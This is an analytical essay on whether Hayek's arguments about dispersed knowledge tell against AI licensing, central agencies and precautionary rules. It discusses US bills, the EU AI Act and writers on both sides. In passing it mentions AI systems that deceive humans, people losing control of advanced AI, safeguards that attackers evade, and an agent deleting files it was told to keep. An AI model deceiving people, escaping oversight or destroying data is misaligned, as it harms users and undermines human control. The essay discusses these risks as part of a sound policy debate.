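# Hayek's "Pretence of Knowledge" in the Dispute over Centralized AI Regulation

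## What Hayek argued and which AI rules it is used against

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who argued against central economic planning for most of his career and shared the 1974 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Science. His best-known argument, called the knowledge problem, is that an authority cannot assemble the facts it would need to direct an economy well, because they exist only in scattered pieces in the heads of millions of people. The pretence of knowledge, which gave his Nobel lecture its title, is the related fault of acting as if science gave exact knowledge of a complex social order when it does not.

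Opponents of AI regulation have taken up both ideas. They argue that an official who must decide whether a new AI system is safe enough to build or release is in the same position as Hayek's central planner, with too little information and too much confidence. Their critics answer that market prices don't signal a coming catastrophe, and that a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the most capable systems. Hayek wrote the two texts behind the argument long before this dispute, about wages, inflation and the supply of tin, so it matters exactly what he claimed in them.

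### The 1945 essay

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has the data needed to work out the best use of a society's resources. What people know about their circumstances is incomplete, often contradictory, and spread among all of them. If one mind did know everybody's preferences and all the available means, it could find the best use by logic alone. Economists had already shown mathematically that, under the best use, the rate at which it is worth giving up a little of one good for a little of another must be the same in all their uses.

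Hayek argued that anyone who decides how to use resources is planning, so the dispute about "planning" is about who should do it. One authority can plan for the whole economy, or many separate people can plan for themselves and compete. He placed a third option between these, delegating planning to organized industries, "or, in other words, monopoly", and remarked that few people like it when they see it. He gave this option only one sentence, but it matters more in an industry where only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, compete.

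Hayek thought the better arrangement is the one that makes fuller use of existing knowledge, and that which one does so depends on the kind of knowledge. He allowed that a body of suitably chosen experts may be best placed to command the available scientific knowledge, a concession that bears directly on safety regulation. But he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts, and that scientific knowledge is a small part of the whole. The larger part is local knowledge, which he described as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week, and someone on a factory floor knows that a machine is standing idle. None of this is a general rule that an expert could learn from a textbook, and society loses the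 use of it unless the people who have it make the decisions or actively cooperate in them.

Hayek then rejected the argument that modern production is mostly routine, so that a planner needs to make decisions only occasionally, when somebody builds a new factory. He thought businessmen knew that managers struggle constantly to keep costs from rising, and that two firms with the same equipment can produce at very different costs. National totals stay steady because people adjust every day to things they did not know the day before, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. An economist who watches only the totals misses these adjustments.

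Local knowledge therefore cannot reach a central board as statistics, because compiling a statistic means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may be crucial to a decision. So the planner "will have to find some way or other" of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot". Taken strictly, this argument concerns only who should make decisions that depend on local knowledge. It does not establish that a central body is incompetent to decide other matters.

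The man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings. Hayek's solution to this problem is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of supply fails. Most users of tin never learn which has happened, and don't need to. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it. Those who know of the new demand switch supplies towards it, others fill the resulting gap from further sources, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes, and everything made with any of them. Tens of thousands of people economize on tin without anyone ordering them to. Hayek compared the price system to a system of telecommunications in which each producer watches a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

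Hayek wrote that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they grow more rigid, but he was impressed that people "move in the right direction" at all. His example also assumes, though he had no need to say so, that tin has a price and that its users pay it.

The essay concluded Hayek's side of a long debate. Ludwig von Mises, his older colleague, had argued 25 years earlier that a complex economy cannot calculate rationally without market prices. Joseph Schumpeter, another Austrian-born economist, thought theory had answered this by showing that consumers who value finished goods thereby also value the labour and machines used to make them. Hayek objected that one valuation implies the other only for a mind that also knows the supply conditions of every input, and no such mind exists. Even if all the facts together would determine a solution, that doesn't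 explain how people who each know only some of them could reach it. A defender of AI licensing who lists what a well-informed regulator would do still has to explain how people who each hold only part of the relevant information could reach those decisions.

### The 1974 lecture

*The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) criticizes economic policy and does not discuss the safety of products or machines. Inflation was accelerating across the Western economies, and Hayek blamed policies that most economists had recommended. He told his audience that "as a profession we have made a mess of things". He traced the mistake to the theory that total employment rises and falls with total demand for goods and services, so that a government can secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough.

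Hayek himself attributed unemployment to a mismatch between the goods people want and the goods that labour and other resources are used to produce. This mismatch usually arises because monopolies or governments have fixed prices and wages. New money hides it for a while by drawing workers into jobs that last only as long as the money keeps flowing at the same rate, or perhaps at an ever faster one.

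Hayek thought economists preferred the other theory because it had quantitative evidence behind it. Physicists measure what their theory identifies as important, he argued, but social scientists often treat as important whatever they can measure and disregard the rest as unscientific. A false theory may then have better "scientific" evidence than a true one. This reasoning conveniently protects Hayek's own account, because he admitted that nobody could measure its central quantity, the gap between actual wages and the wages that would clear the market. He did say that a general rise in wages would refute his account if it caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant.

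Hayek's complaint about measurement rests on a distinction he took from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In unorganized complexity, such as a gas made up of many molecules, statistics about the parts are enough to predict the whole. In organized complexity, such as a market, the result also depends on how the individual parts connect, so a specific prediction requires full information about each element rather than averages. Hayek mentioned in passing that such structures show their typical properties only when they have many elements. For example, competition produces its results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons". Anyone who cites the lecture in favour of leaving AI to competition has to address that condition.

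Hayek held that science can offer what he called pattern predictions about systems of organized complexity. His example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the result, the spectator would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. Hayek counted pattern predictions as real science because they can be refuted, though he considered them second best. He did not expect computers to remove this limit. He said a modern computer could easily derive the prediction if it had all the particular facts, but the difficulty lies in getting them. He cited the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century, who held that the exact "mathematical price" of a thing depends on so many circumstances that only God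 knows it.

The part of Hayek's lecture most relevant to present-day warnings about AI is his complaint about *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which forecast that growth in population and industry would reach physical limits. He said the media had given the report enormous publicity but kept quiet about the devastating criticism from competent experts. He saw this as an example of how people can misuse the prestige of science. The complaint was an aside, and he did not say how a government should act on a warning of disaster that might be right.

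Towards the end, Hayek distinguished the physical sciences from social affairs, and the AI dispute involves both. In the physical sciences, there may be little harm in attempting the impossible, since even an over-confident experiment may teach something. In social affairs, the false belief that some power would do good tends to lead people to give an authority the means to coerce others. Even a power that is not bad in itself is likely to interfere with the market's unplanned ordering. He asked policymakers to provide the right environment for growth, as a gardener does, rather than shape the result as a craftsman does. His closing warning is much harsher. Striving to control society, he said, makes a man a tyrant over his fellows and may make him "the destroyer of a civilization which no brain has designed". Readers who focus only on this warning miss that the gardener comparison leaves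 room for some rules, which Hayek accepted elsewhere.

### Licences, agencies and precautionary rules

Opponents of centralized AI regulation use Hayek's argument against three kinds of rule. A licensing regime requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing an AI system. A central agency is a single public body that regulates AI in every field, instead of leaving it to the separate regulators for medicine, banking or aviation. A precautionary rule restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. Real proposals mix the three, because licensing needs a body to issue the licences and usually puts a burden of proof on applicants. Opponents would rather keep the default that the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation, under which people may experiment without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear.

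None of these rules sets wages or allocates materials such as tin. To apply Hayek's knowledge problem to them, an opponent has to show that judging an AI system requires local knowledge or specific predictions about a complex order, rather than the scientific knowledge that Hayek accepted well-chosen experts could have.

The most sweeping American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, contains all three kinds. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced plans for the bill on 3 September 2026. The announcement included a statement from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The two introduced the bill on 23 September, and it is before Congress as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026),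 it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a scientific advisory board. Companies would file plans with the department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before deploying one to the public.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the licence is a charter, which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need from the department, and that the sponsors' summary sets the compute threshold for "advanced" at 10^25 training operations. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) says the department's secretary could change that threshold as the technology advances and would have complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and individual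 employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

Work on advanced systems would stop immediately and resume only when the department had its staff and rules. Superintelligence would remain illegal permanently, so the drafters have to define it. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which predates the bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the introduced bill describe systems that exceed human performance, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

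The bill also bans any system with even one "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research, so by the sponsors' description the ban would cover systems already in use. That is a fair reading of the words it quotes. It also shows how difficult the clause would be to enforce, since whoever enforces it must forecast what a trait might lead to.

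Sanders also bases his argument on how little is known about where AI is heading. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that it is "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next, and that leaders who admit they are losing control should not go further. Hayek's followers see the same ignorance as a reason against giving anyone the power to decide.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the Associated Press report on the bill's introduction, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting calls for more oversight. The Democrats then won the November elections, but Wilkins was unsure whether the party's moderates would back the bill. By mid-November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only AI that designs and builds better AI.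 Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

A second proposal would centralize power without a general licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft under negotiation between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most capable models would have a legal duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They would not need approval before releasing a model, as they would under a licence, but the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, leaving fewer places to try different rules. As of 14 September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing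 how much power the government should hold and who should run the safety tests.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a precautionary rule in nearly pure form. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they met certain duties under an evaluation programme run by the Secretary of Energy. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it too lapses in January unless Congress passes it.

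The European Union's AI Act is the only measure here that is already law. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act is partly precautionary, because providers of systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, must show that the systems meet its requirements before putting them on the market. Makers of general-purpose models need no such approval to release one, but they must provide documentation to the authorities, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand information from them, and in the autumn of 2026 the news site Forkast reported that such requests had gone to more than 30 AI companies. The Commission is trying to collect knowledge from the firms, and how well this can work depends on how much of that knowledge they can write down.

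## The case against licences and a central AI agency

A regulator can demand a company's documents, but opponents of licensing argue that the most important facts about a new AI system are not in anyone's documents, because people learn them only by using it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People find out which designs are safe and useful mainly by trying them.
2. They try them in many different settings, so the lessons end up scattered among them and go out of date as the technology changes.
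3. A licensing body has to decide before most of those trials take place.
4. It will therefore forbid some good designs that nobody ever gets to see, and write early guesses into law.

*Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, which Depp wrote for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group in Washington, takes this argument furthest. Depp holds that no government, federal or state, has the knowledge to regulate AI, and that even the technology's dangers often stay unknown until people use it. This differs slightly from Hayek's 1945 essay, which dealt with knowledge that somebody, such as his shipper, already had. Nobody, in the market or outside it, yet knows what a new AI model will do when a million people use it. The case for letting people try the model is that trying it produces this knowledge, but that case holds only where people can survive their mistakes and correct them.

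### One permit application

Suppose a company asks for permission to release a general AI agent that can use a computer much as an office worker does, reading files, writing and running programs, and sending messages. To decide well, the official would need to know at least the following.

| What the official must know | Who knows it on the day of the application |
|---|---|
| What the agent did in the developer's tests | The developer, which can hand over the results |
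| How well the developer protects the model from theft | The developer's security staff, partly from experience they have never written down |
| How the agent will behave in situations unlike the tests | No one yet |
| Whether its safeguards will stop people who try to get round them | No one yet, since attackers will invent new methods |
| What customers will use it for | Each customer knows a little, and no one yet knows the rest |
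| How much risk a hospital, a bank or a school would accept in return for the benefits | Each of them, often only once it has to choose |
| What people would lose if the official refused | No one yet, and after a refusal perhaps no one ever |

Some who favour safeguards admit, as opponents of regulation do, how little anyone can predict about such an agent. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defends special safeguards for the most capable systems, but writes that researchers do not fully, and arguably do not even mostly, understand how AI systems work or how to control them.

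A licensing official can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a dangerous agent leads to visible harm and probably an inquiry. Refusing a useful one denies people something they never had, so few complain, and a cautious official will tend to refuse. The official might instead approve the agent on condition that a person confirms every program before it runs. That may be sensible given this year's tests, but the condition could easily stay in the rules after somebody has invented a better safeguard, and newcomers would then have to design their agents to meet it.

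The example also shows where the argument is weaker. The developer can hand over its test results, which don't depend on local circumstances. If nobody knows how the agent will behave, the company doesn't know either, and abolishing the licence would let it release the agent anyway. Outsiders may then bear the consequences.

Some trials can come before a licence. Drug regulators let companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers and then on larger groups, and they decide whether to allow general sale after seeing the results. An AI regulator could likewise permit a release to a hundred customers before a general release. The premise that officials must judge before the trials therefore applies in full only to a single yes-or-no decision. Staged releases still cause delay, however, and a small trial may miss a rare failure.

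### What Thierer would allow and what he would restrict

Adam Thierer has made the fullest case for letting people experiment without prior approval. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016, first published in 2014), he argues that anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticized what he called "trial without error". Wildavsky argued that if people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they can do nothing at all, and existing hazards go on causing harm that a new invention might have reduced.

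Thierer's evidence about licensing comes largely from medicine. He quotes Tim Chang, an investor who had never backed a company that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and who says he runs away when a business plan mentions it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called health "just a painful business to be in" because of regulation. These quotations are good evidence that licensing keeps investors away, but they don't show that patients end up worse off. Showing that would also require counting the harmful products the FDA has kept off the market.

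Thierer insists that this is "not an absolutist position". He accepts that governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, and he thinks human cloning and genetic experimentation need more exhaustive examination than most inventions. He says precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. Even in the serious cases, he wants officials to weigh costs against benefits before they restrict anything.

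In an R Street Institute interview about AI, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer repeats the five conditions and joins them with "and", so a harm apparently has to meet all of them. He counts weaponized robots among the genuinely harmful technologies, but calls limits on computing power a "war on computation" and denies that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous.

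Supporters of licensing worry most about people losing control of an advanced AI system, a harm that fits this test badly. It would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree widely about how probable it is and how soon it could happen. Thierer's scheme has no clear place for a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much, because an official who knows too little to license the agent also knows too little to estimate a restriction's benefits and harms. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge cannot settle who should bear it, because that depends on which mistakes would be worse.

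Some people who worry about AI risk have still taken the argument seriously. Thierer builds on Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts "dynamism", or progress through decentralized trial and error, with "stasis", the wish to hold the future to a plan. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who thinks there is plenty to criticize in the AI safety community's ideas, read the book on Thierer's recommendation. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she writes that it explains the AI safety disputes of 2023 and 2024 surprisingly well.

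### Hayek's lecture against AI alignment

Thierer applied Hayek's 1974 lecture to AI policy in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal on 29 September 2026. The essay responds to politicians' calls for an AI pause and for new government powers over AI. Thierer lists proposals for FDA-style licensing, government "kill switches" and the nationalization of leading laboratories, and traces them all to fears about alignment, meaning laboratories' efforts to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values.

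He argues that Hayek would say nobody can compute alignment like an equation, and that treating it as one leads to authoritarian proposals. He quotes the lecture's closing warning about tyranny. He concludes that technical alignment can be a pretext for political control, and asks whose values the systems would follow and who would have the authority to impose them. A day later, Clark (2026) applied Hayek's phrase to the same subject in *The Pretense of Knowledge Now Meets AI Safety*, published on the conservative site RedState.

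Thierer's questions are worth asking about any law that would set the values of AI systems, but they have much less force against alignment as engineering. Someone trying to stop an agent from deleting files it was told to keep does not need to know the preferences of a whole society. Hayek warned about power over people, and he worried much less about over-confidence in the physical sciences.

Thierer also reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter calling for "pacing the frontier", and that the heads of several major laboratories asked for government help in slowing the use of AI to improve itself. This complicates his case, because these people are the closest the industry has to Hayek's man on the spot. Anyone who respects local knowledge has some reason to take their warning seriously, though the laboratory heads may also have commercial reasons for wanting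 government involved.

### Andreessen's manifesto and Farrell's criticism

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is the most combative writer on this side. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he declares that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system". He argues that all actual information is at the edges, with the people closest to the buyer, and that the centre "knows nothing". This passage is about central economic planning and does not mention licences or safety rules. It also goes further than Hayek did, given Hayek's concession about scientific experts.

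Andreessen attacks precaution much later, under the heading "The Enemy", and does not cite Hayek there. He writes that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and calls it "deeply immoral". Elsewhere he says that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

The idea of local knowledge connects the two passages. In a list of values between them, Andreessen says he believes in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions, not in playing God". Under "The Enemy" he then accuses credentialed experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives" while insulated from the consequences. A reader could infer from these statements that a safety regulator is a small central planner. Andreessen never argues for that claim, and the manifesto gives no reason to think that judging a product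 requires the same knowledge as running an economy.

*Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accepts that Soviet-style command economies are no answer but objects that the sentence about Hayek is true only on a "vapid definition" of "centralized". On the same blog, the political scientist Henry Farrell went further in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023). He points out that Hayek ferociously criticized the "religion of the engineers", his name for the followers of the French social thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who believed that an elite could rebuild society on rational lines in the name of inevitable progress. Farrell sees the same faith in Andreessen, except that Andreessen puts his faith in markets and the Saint-Simonians put theirs in the state. In his view, both use a grand vision of the future to dismiss present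 disagreements, and both treat critics of a small, self-appointed elite as enemies of progress.

Farrell is critical of Hayek, however. He thinks Hayek helped justify the ambitions of today's founders by suggesting that wealthy elites would and should guide a system that looks decentralized.

Farrell's criticism applies well to the manifesto's confidence, which is its own pretence of knowledge. Andreessen forecasts that the population could easily reach 50 billion and that people will settle other planets, and he says he believes technology can solve every material problem. But the criticism does not weaken the permit example, because Andreessen's over-confidence does not make the official any less ignorant of how the agent will behave.

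### General law instead of AI statutes

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, extends the argument against licences to all AI-specific statutes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing general law on fraud, contract, property and injury can already govern AI. Judges apply these old principles to new facts one case at a time, so no legislature has to foresee every invention. He does not rule out new law, but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general".

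Dickinson uses self-driving cars as an example. To regulate them, lawmakers would need scientific knowledge of sensors and algorithms, which is already hard to get. They would also need to know how people in each community behave in traffic, what risks each person will accept, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Much of this knowledge is unspoken, and some of it does not exist until a person has to choose. Dickinson recalls buying a house and not knowing how much fire insurance to want until it was time to decide. More data and better AI would not help a legislature collect that kind of knowledge.

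His other main example is alcohol. After at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, so he doubts that legislators can write wise rules for generative AI today. "Error becomes law," he writes, when they turn a guess into a binding rule.

The example supports less than Dickinson wants. Governments can ban drunk driving without settling the effects of a daily glass of wine, because they know enough about that one danger. He also asks what lawmakers would have to know to write a law that maximizes welfare, when a useful law only has to do better than having no such law. His test comes close to the "nirvana fallacy" he criticizes lawmakers for later in the article, which is judging an imperfect arrangement against an ideal that nobody can achieve.

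Dickinson is more persuasive about rules meant to cover many different uses. He asks whether the benefit of suppressing deceptive deepfakes in election campaigns outweighs the loss of AI-made political parody that creators withhold for fear of a lawsuit. Nobody knows, and the answer surely varies from case to case. A court can examine the particular video, but usually only after the video has done its damage.

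### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Opponents of a central agency often conflate Hayek's argument about knowledge with a separate argument about incentives, which is that even an official who knew everything could make bad decisions under pressure from interest groups. The incentive argument comes from public choice economics, which studies regulators and politicians as people with interests of their own. The field's best-known idea is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

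Ball notes that capture does not require corruption. Officials who deal with the same firms every day, on technical matters that the firms understand better, find it hard not to defer to them. But he worries more about the professions that AI threatens, including law, medicine, teaching and finance, than about AI companies, since technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. A single agency with power over general AI systems would give these professions a "legal chokepoint". They could press the agency, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because they are political and no technical body can resolve them.

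Thierer and Dickinson are more suspicious of the AI companies. In his R Street Institute interview, Thierer repeats the common charge that they want regulation to protect their market position. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. One letter about a foreign competitor is weak evidence that the industry wants licensing.

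Dickinson's better example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, using some wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs. Dickinson acknowledges that the law also gave people meaningful new rights, so it was still useful even though capture made it worse.

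Hayek's argument about knowledge and Ball's argument about lobbying overlap when an official who knows too little has to ask the regulated firms for information, because the firms can then choose what to explain and how. The arguments still call for different remedies, and showing that regulators can learn enough would answer only Hayek's. Independent testing would tell the official more about the AI agent, but it would not stop a professional association from lobbying the official's superiors. Dividing an agency's powers among several bodies would give lobbyists less to gain from any one of them, but the regulators would know no more about AI than before.

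Ball also worries about resources. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has too little funding from Congress and outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had bipartisan support. But he acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able staff.

### From planning an economy to licensing a product

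Acemoglu (2023) observes that Hayek's critique of central planning has supported objections to "all kinds of regulation" for decades. People who extend the critique in this way usually give too little argument for doing so. A licensing official, unlike a central planner, leaves prices, quantities and customers to the market and decides only whether a product is too dangerous to release. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a new airliner without knowing which routes it will fly or what passengers will pay. They need scientific knowledge, such as whether the wings will hold, rather than local knowledge.

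Opponents can answer that a general AI system is not much like an airliner. An airliner does one job, and engineers have studied its failures for decades. An AI agent may draft contracts in one office and adjust medical records in another, so its safety depends on the setting. An agency that had to approve such systems for every purpose would in effect decide which industries may use AI and on what terms, which begins to resemble planning.

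This answer succeeds against a broad agency that must judge fairness, employment, accuracy and safety. It is much weaker against a licence based on a few severe dangers. For example, whether a model can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon does not depend on conditions in a particular office or town.

Defenders of licensing reply that a narrow licence requires only evidence that experts can gather, and only from a few companies. Ball opposes a central regulator but agrees with part of this reply. He writes that so few firms build frontier systems that their work is relatively easy for the law to observe, and that even free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. Defenders add that when even the developer cannot predict what a system will do, that ignorance is a reason to require more evidence before release. Opponents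 can fairly respond that no experiment can determine how much risk is too much, but the same is true of airliners and medicines, and legislatures set limits for both.

Doubts about officials' knowledge can lead people to favour a stricter rule. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the economist's case against pre-emptive AI rules. In a reply, one reader agrees that government regulation of AI would probably work out badly, but prefers an international pause on development because it demands less technical competence from governments. To reject that conclusion, an opponent of licensing has to argue that continued development is likely to do more good than harm, and officials' ignorance is not evidence for that claim.

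## The case that markets lack the knowledge too

Officials' ignorance is an argument against licensing only if someone else would decide better. Critics of Hayek's argument doubt that the market would decide better about catastrophic risks from AI.

### Harm that no price includes

In Hayek's example, users of tin economize because they have to pay for it. If mining the tin poisoned a river and the mine paid nothing for the damage, tin would be too cheap and people would use too much of it, even in a market that otherwise worked as he described. The damage to the river is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

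In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that with AI, the problem concerns strangers more than customers. Customers harmed by an AI system can demand compensation or switch to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. The developer will tend to spend too little on protecting strangers because they have no business to withdraw.

The gap can be large. Suppose an AI project would earn its developer $10 billion but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $100 billion, ten times the gain. If the developer could pay at most $1 trillion before its money ran out, its own expected payment is only $1 billion, so it still expects to come out $9 billion ahead.

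| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Worth it for society? | Worth it for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | Breaks even | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | No | Breaks even |

When the odds are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a developer that cares only about money will go ahead with a project that society should refuse, even if it knows the odds exactly. Giving it more information would therefore not help.

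The example leaves out two things that favour the developer. Its directors would suffer in a global disaster too, so they have a reason to be careful that doesn't appear in the accounts. Customers also usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If the total benefit to society were $100 billion, society would break even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 instead.

A follower of Hayek can answer that the regulator doesn't know the odds either. To judge this project, an official would have to know whether the chance of disaster is above or below 1 in 10,000, and nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened. Informed people disagree even about much larger probabilities. Matthew Petti reported in Reason in September 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, sees a 10% chance of the company's product causing human extinction within a decade.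 Petti thinks an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence drives many such fears.

This reply is right about the official, but it doesn't improve the developer's decision. The developer goes ahead at any chance below 1 in 100, and this standard is lax because of the limit on what the developer can pay, not because of anything it knows. If everyone agreed that the chance was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the official would be right to refuse, but the developer would still want to proceed. If the estimates ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10, the right decision would depend on how much weight each estimate deserved, which can't be determined by this arithmetic.

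### The regulations Hayek accepted

Hayek did not think the market could price everything. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his book against central planning, he warned readers not to confuse his position with "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude", and in the third chapter he accepted two kinds of rule that bear on AI.

The first kind restricts how producers may make things. Hayek wrote that banning "certain poisonous substances", or requiring special precautions in their use, is "fully compatible with the preservation of competition". Such a rule must bind all producers equally and must not be used to control prices or quantities indirectly. Beyond that, the only question is whether its advantages exceed its social costs.

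The second kind deals with damage that nobody can effectively charge to the owner of the property that causes it. Hayek's examples include deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases, he wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", and accepted direct regulation by an authority as that substitute. He added that the need for regulation in these cases is no reason to suppress competition where it can work.

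Nobody can therefore fairly cite Hayek against every AI safety rule. A requirement that all frontier developers protect their models from theft is much like the special precautions he accepted. Licences are harder to reconcile with his views, because he also insisted that entry into a trade be open to all on equal terms. A licence granted to every applicant who meets a published standard could satisfy that condition, but one that depends on an official's forecast or limits how many firms may compete probably could not.

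The comparison with poisons has a weakness, since people usually know a substance is poisonous before they ban it. Hayek treated whether the gains from a rule exceed its costs as the only question left, but for AI this is the question people disagree about most.

### Mistakes that people survive

Trial and error works well in a market because most errors are small. When a firm loses money on a bad product, other firms avoid the same mistake. They can only do so if they survive the error and can see what went wrong, which Thierer recognizes in his exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

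The economist Tyler Cowen drew a bolder conclusion from Hayek on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2023. He argued that nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee the results of AI. In his view, people who argue about AI for long enough become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than a future that works. At some point, Cowen wrote, "your inner Hayekian" has to take over, and society should go ahead with AI.

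Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, also from 2023. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Having no idea what to expect would not reassure anyone.

Alexander then looks for a better argument behind Cowen's conclusion and considers three:

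- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the starting estimate for AI should be very low. Alexander replies that the estimate depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have killed nobody off, but by his count more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander replies that the outcomes aren't equally likely, and that anyone could lower the figure further by inventing more of them.
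- Nobody has proved the danger, so people should treat it as zero. Alexander compares this with early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

The first reply is the weakest as history, since some of those older species may have evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them. But Alexander does not mention that the record of harmless inventions is biased. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to compile the record, so any record that exists will look reassuring.

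Alexander is also unconvincing when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. By that rule, the aliens would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of coming to trade and a 50% chance of being long dead, and these can't all be right. His own estimate that AI had a 33% chance of causing human extinction needs separate support, as he accepts any estimate does.

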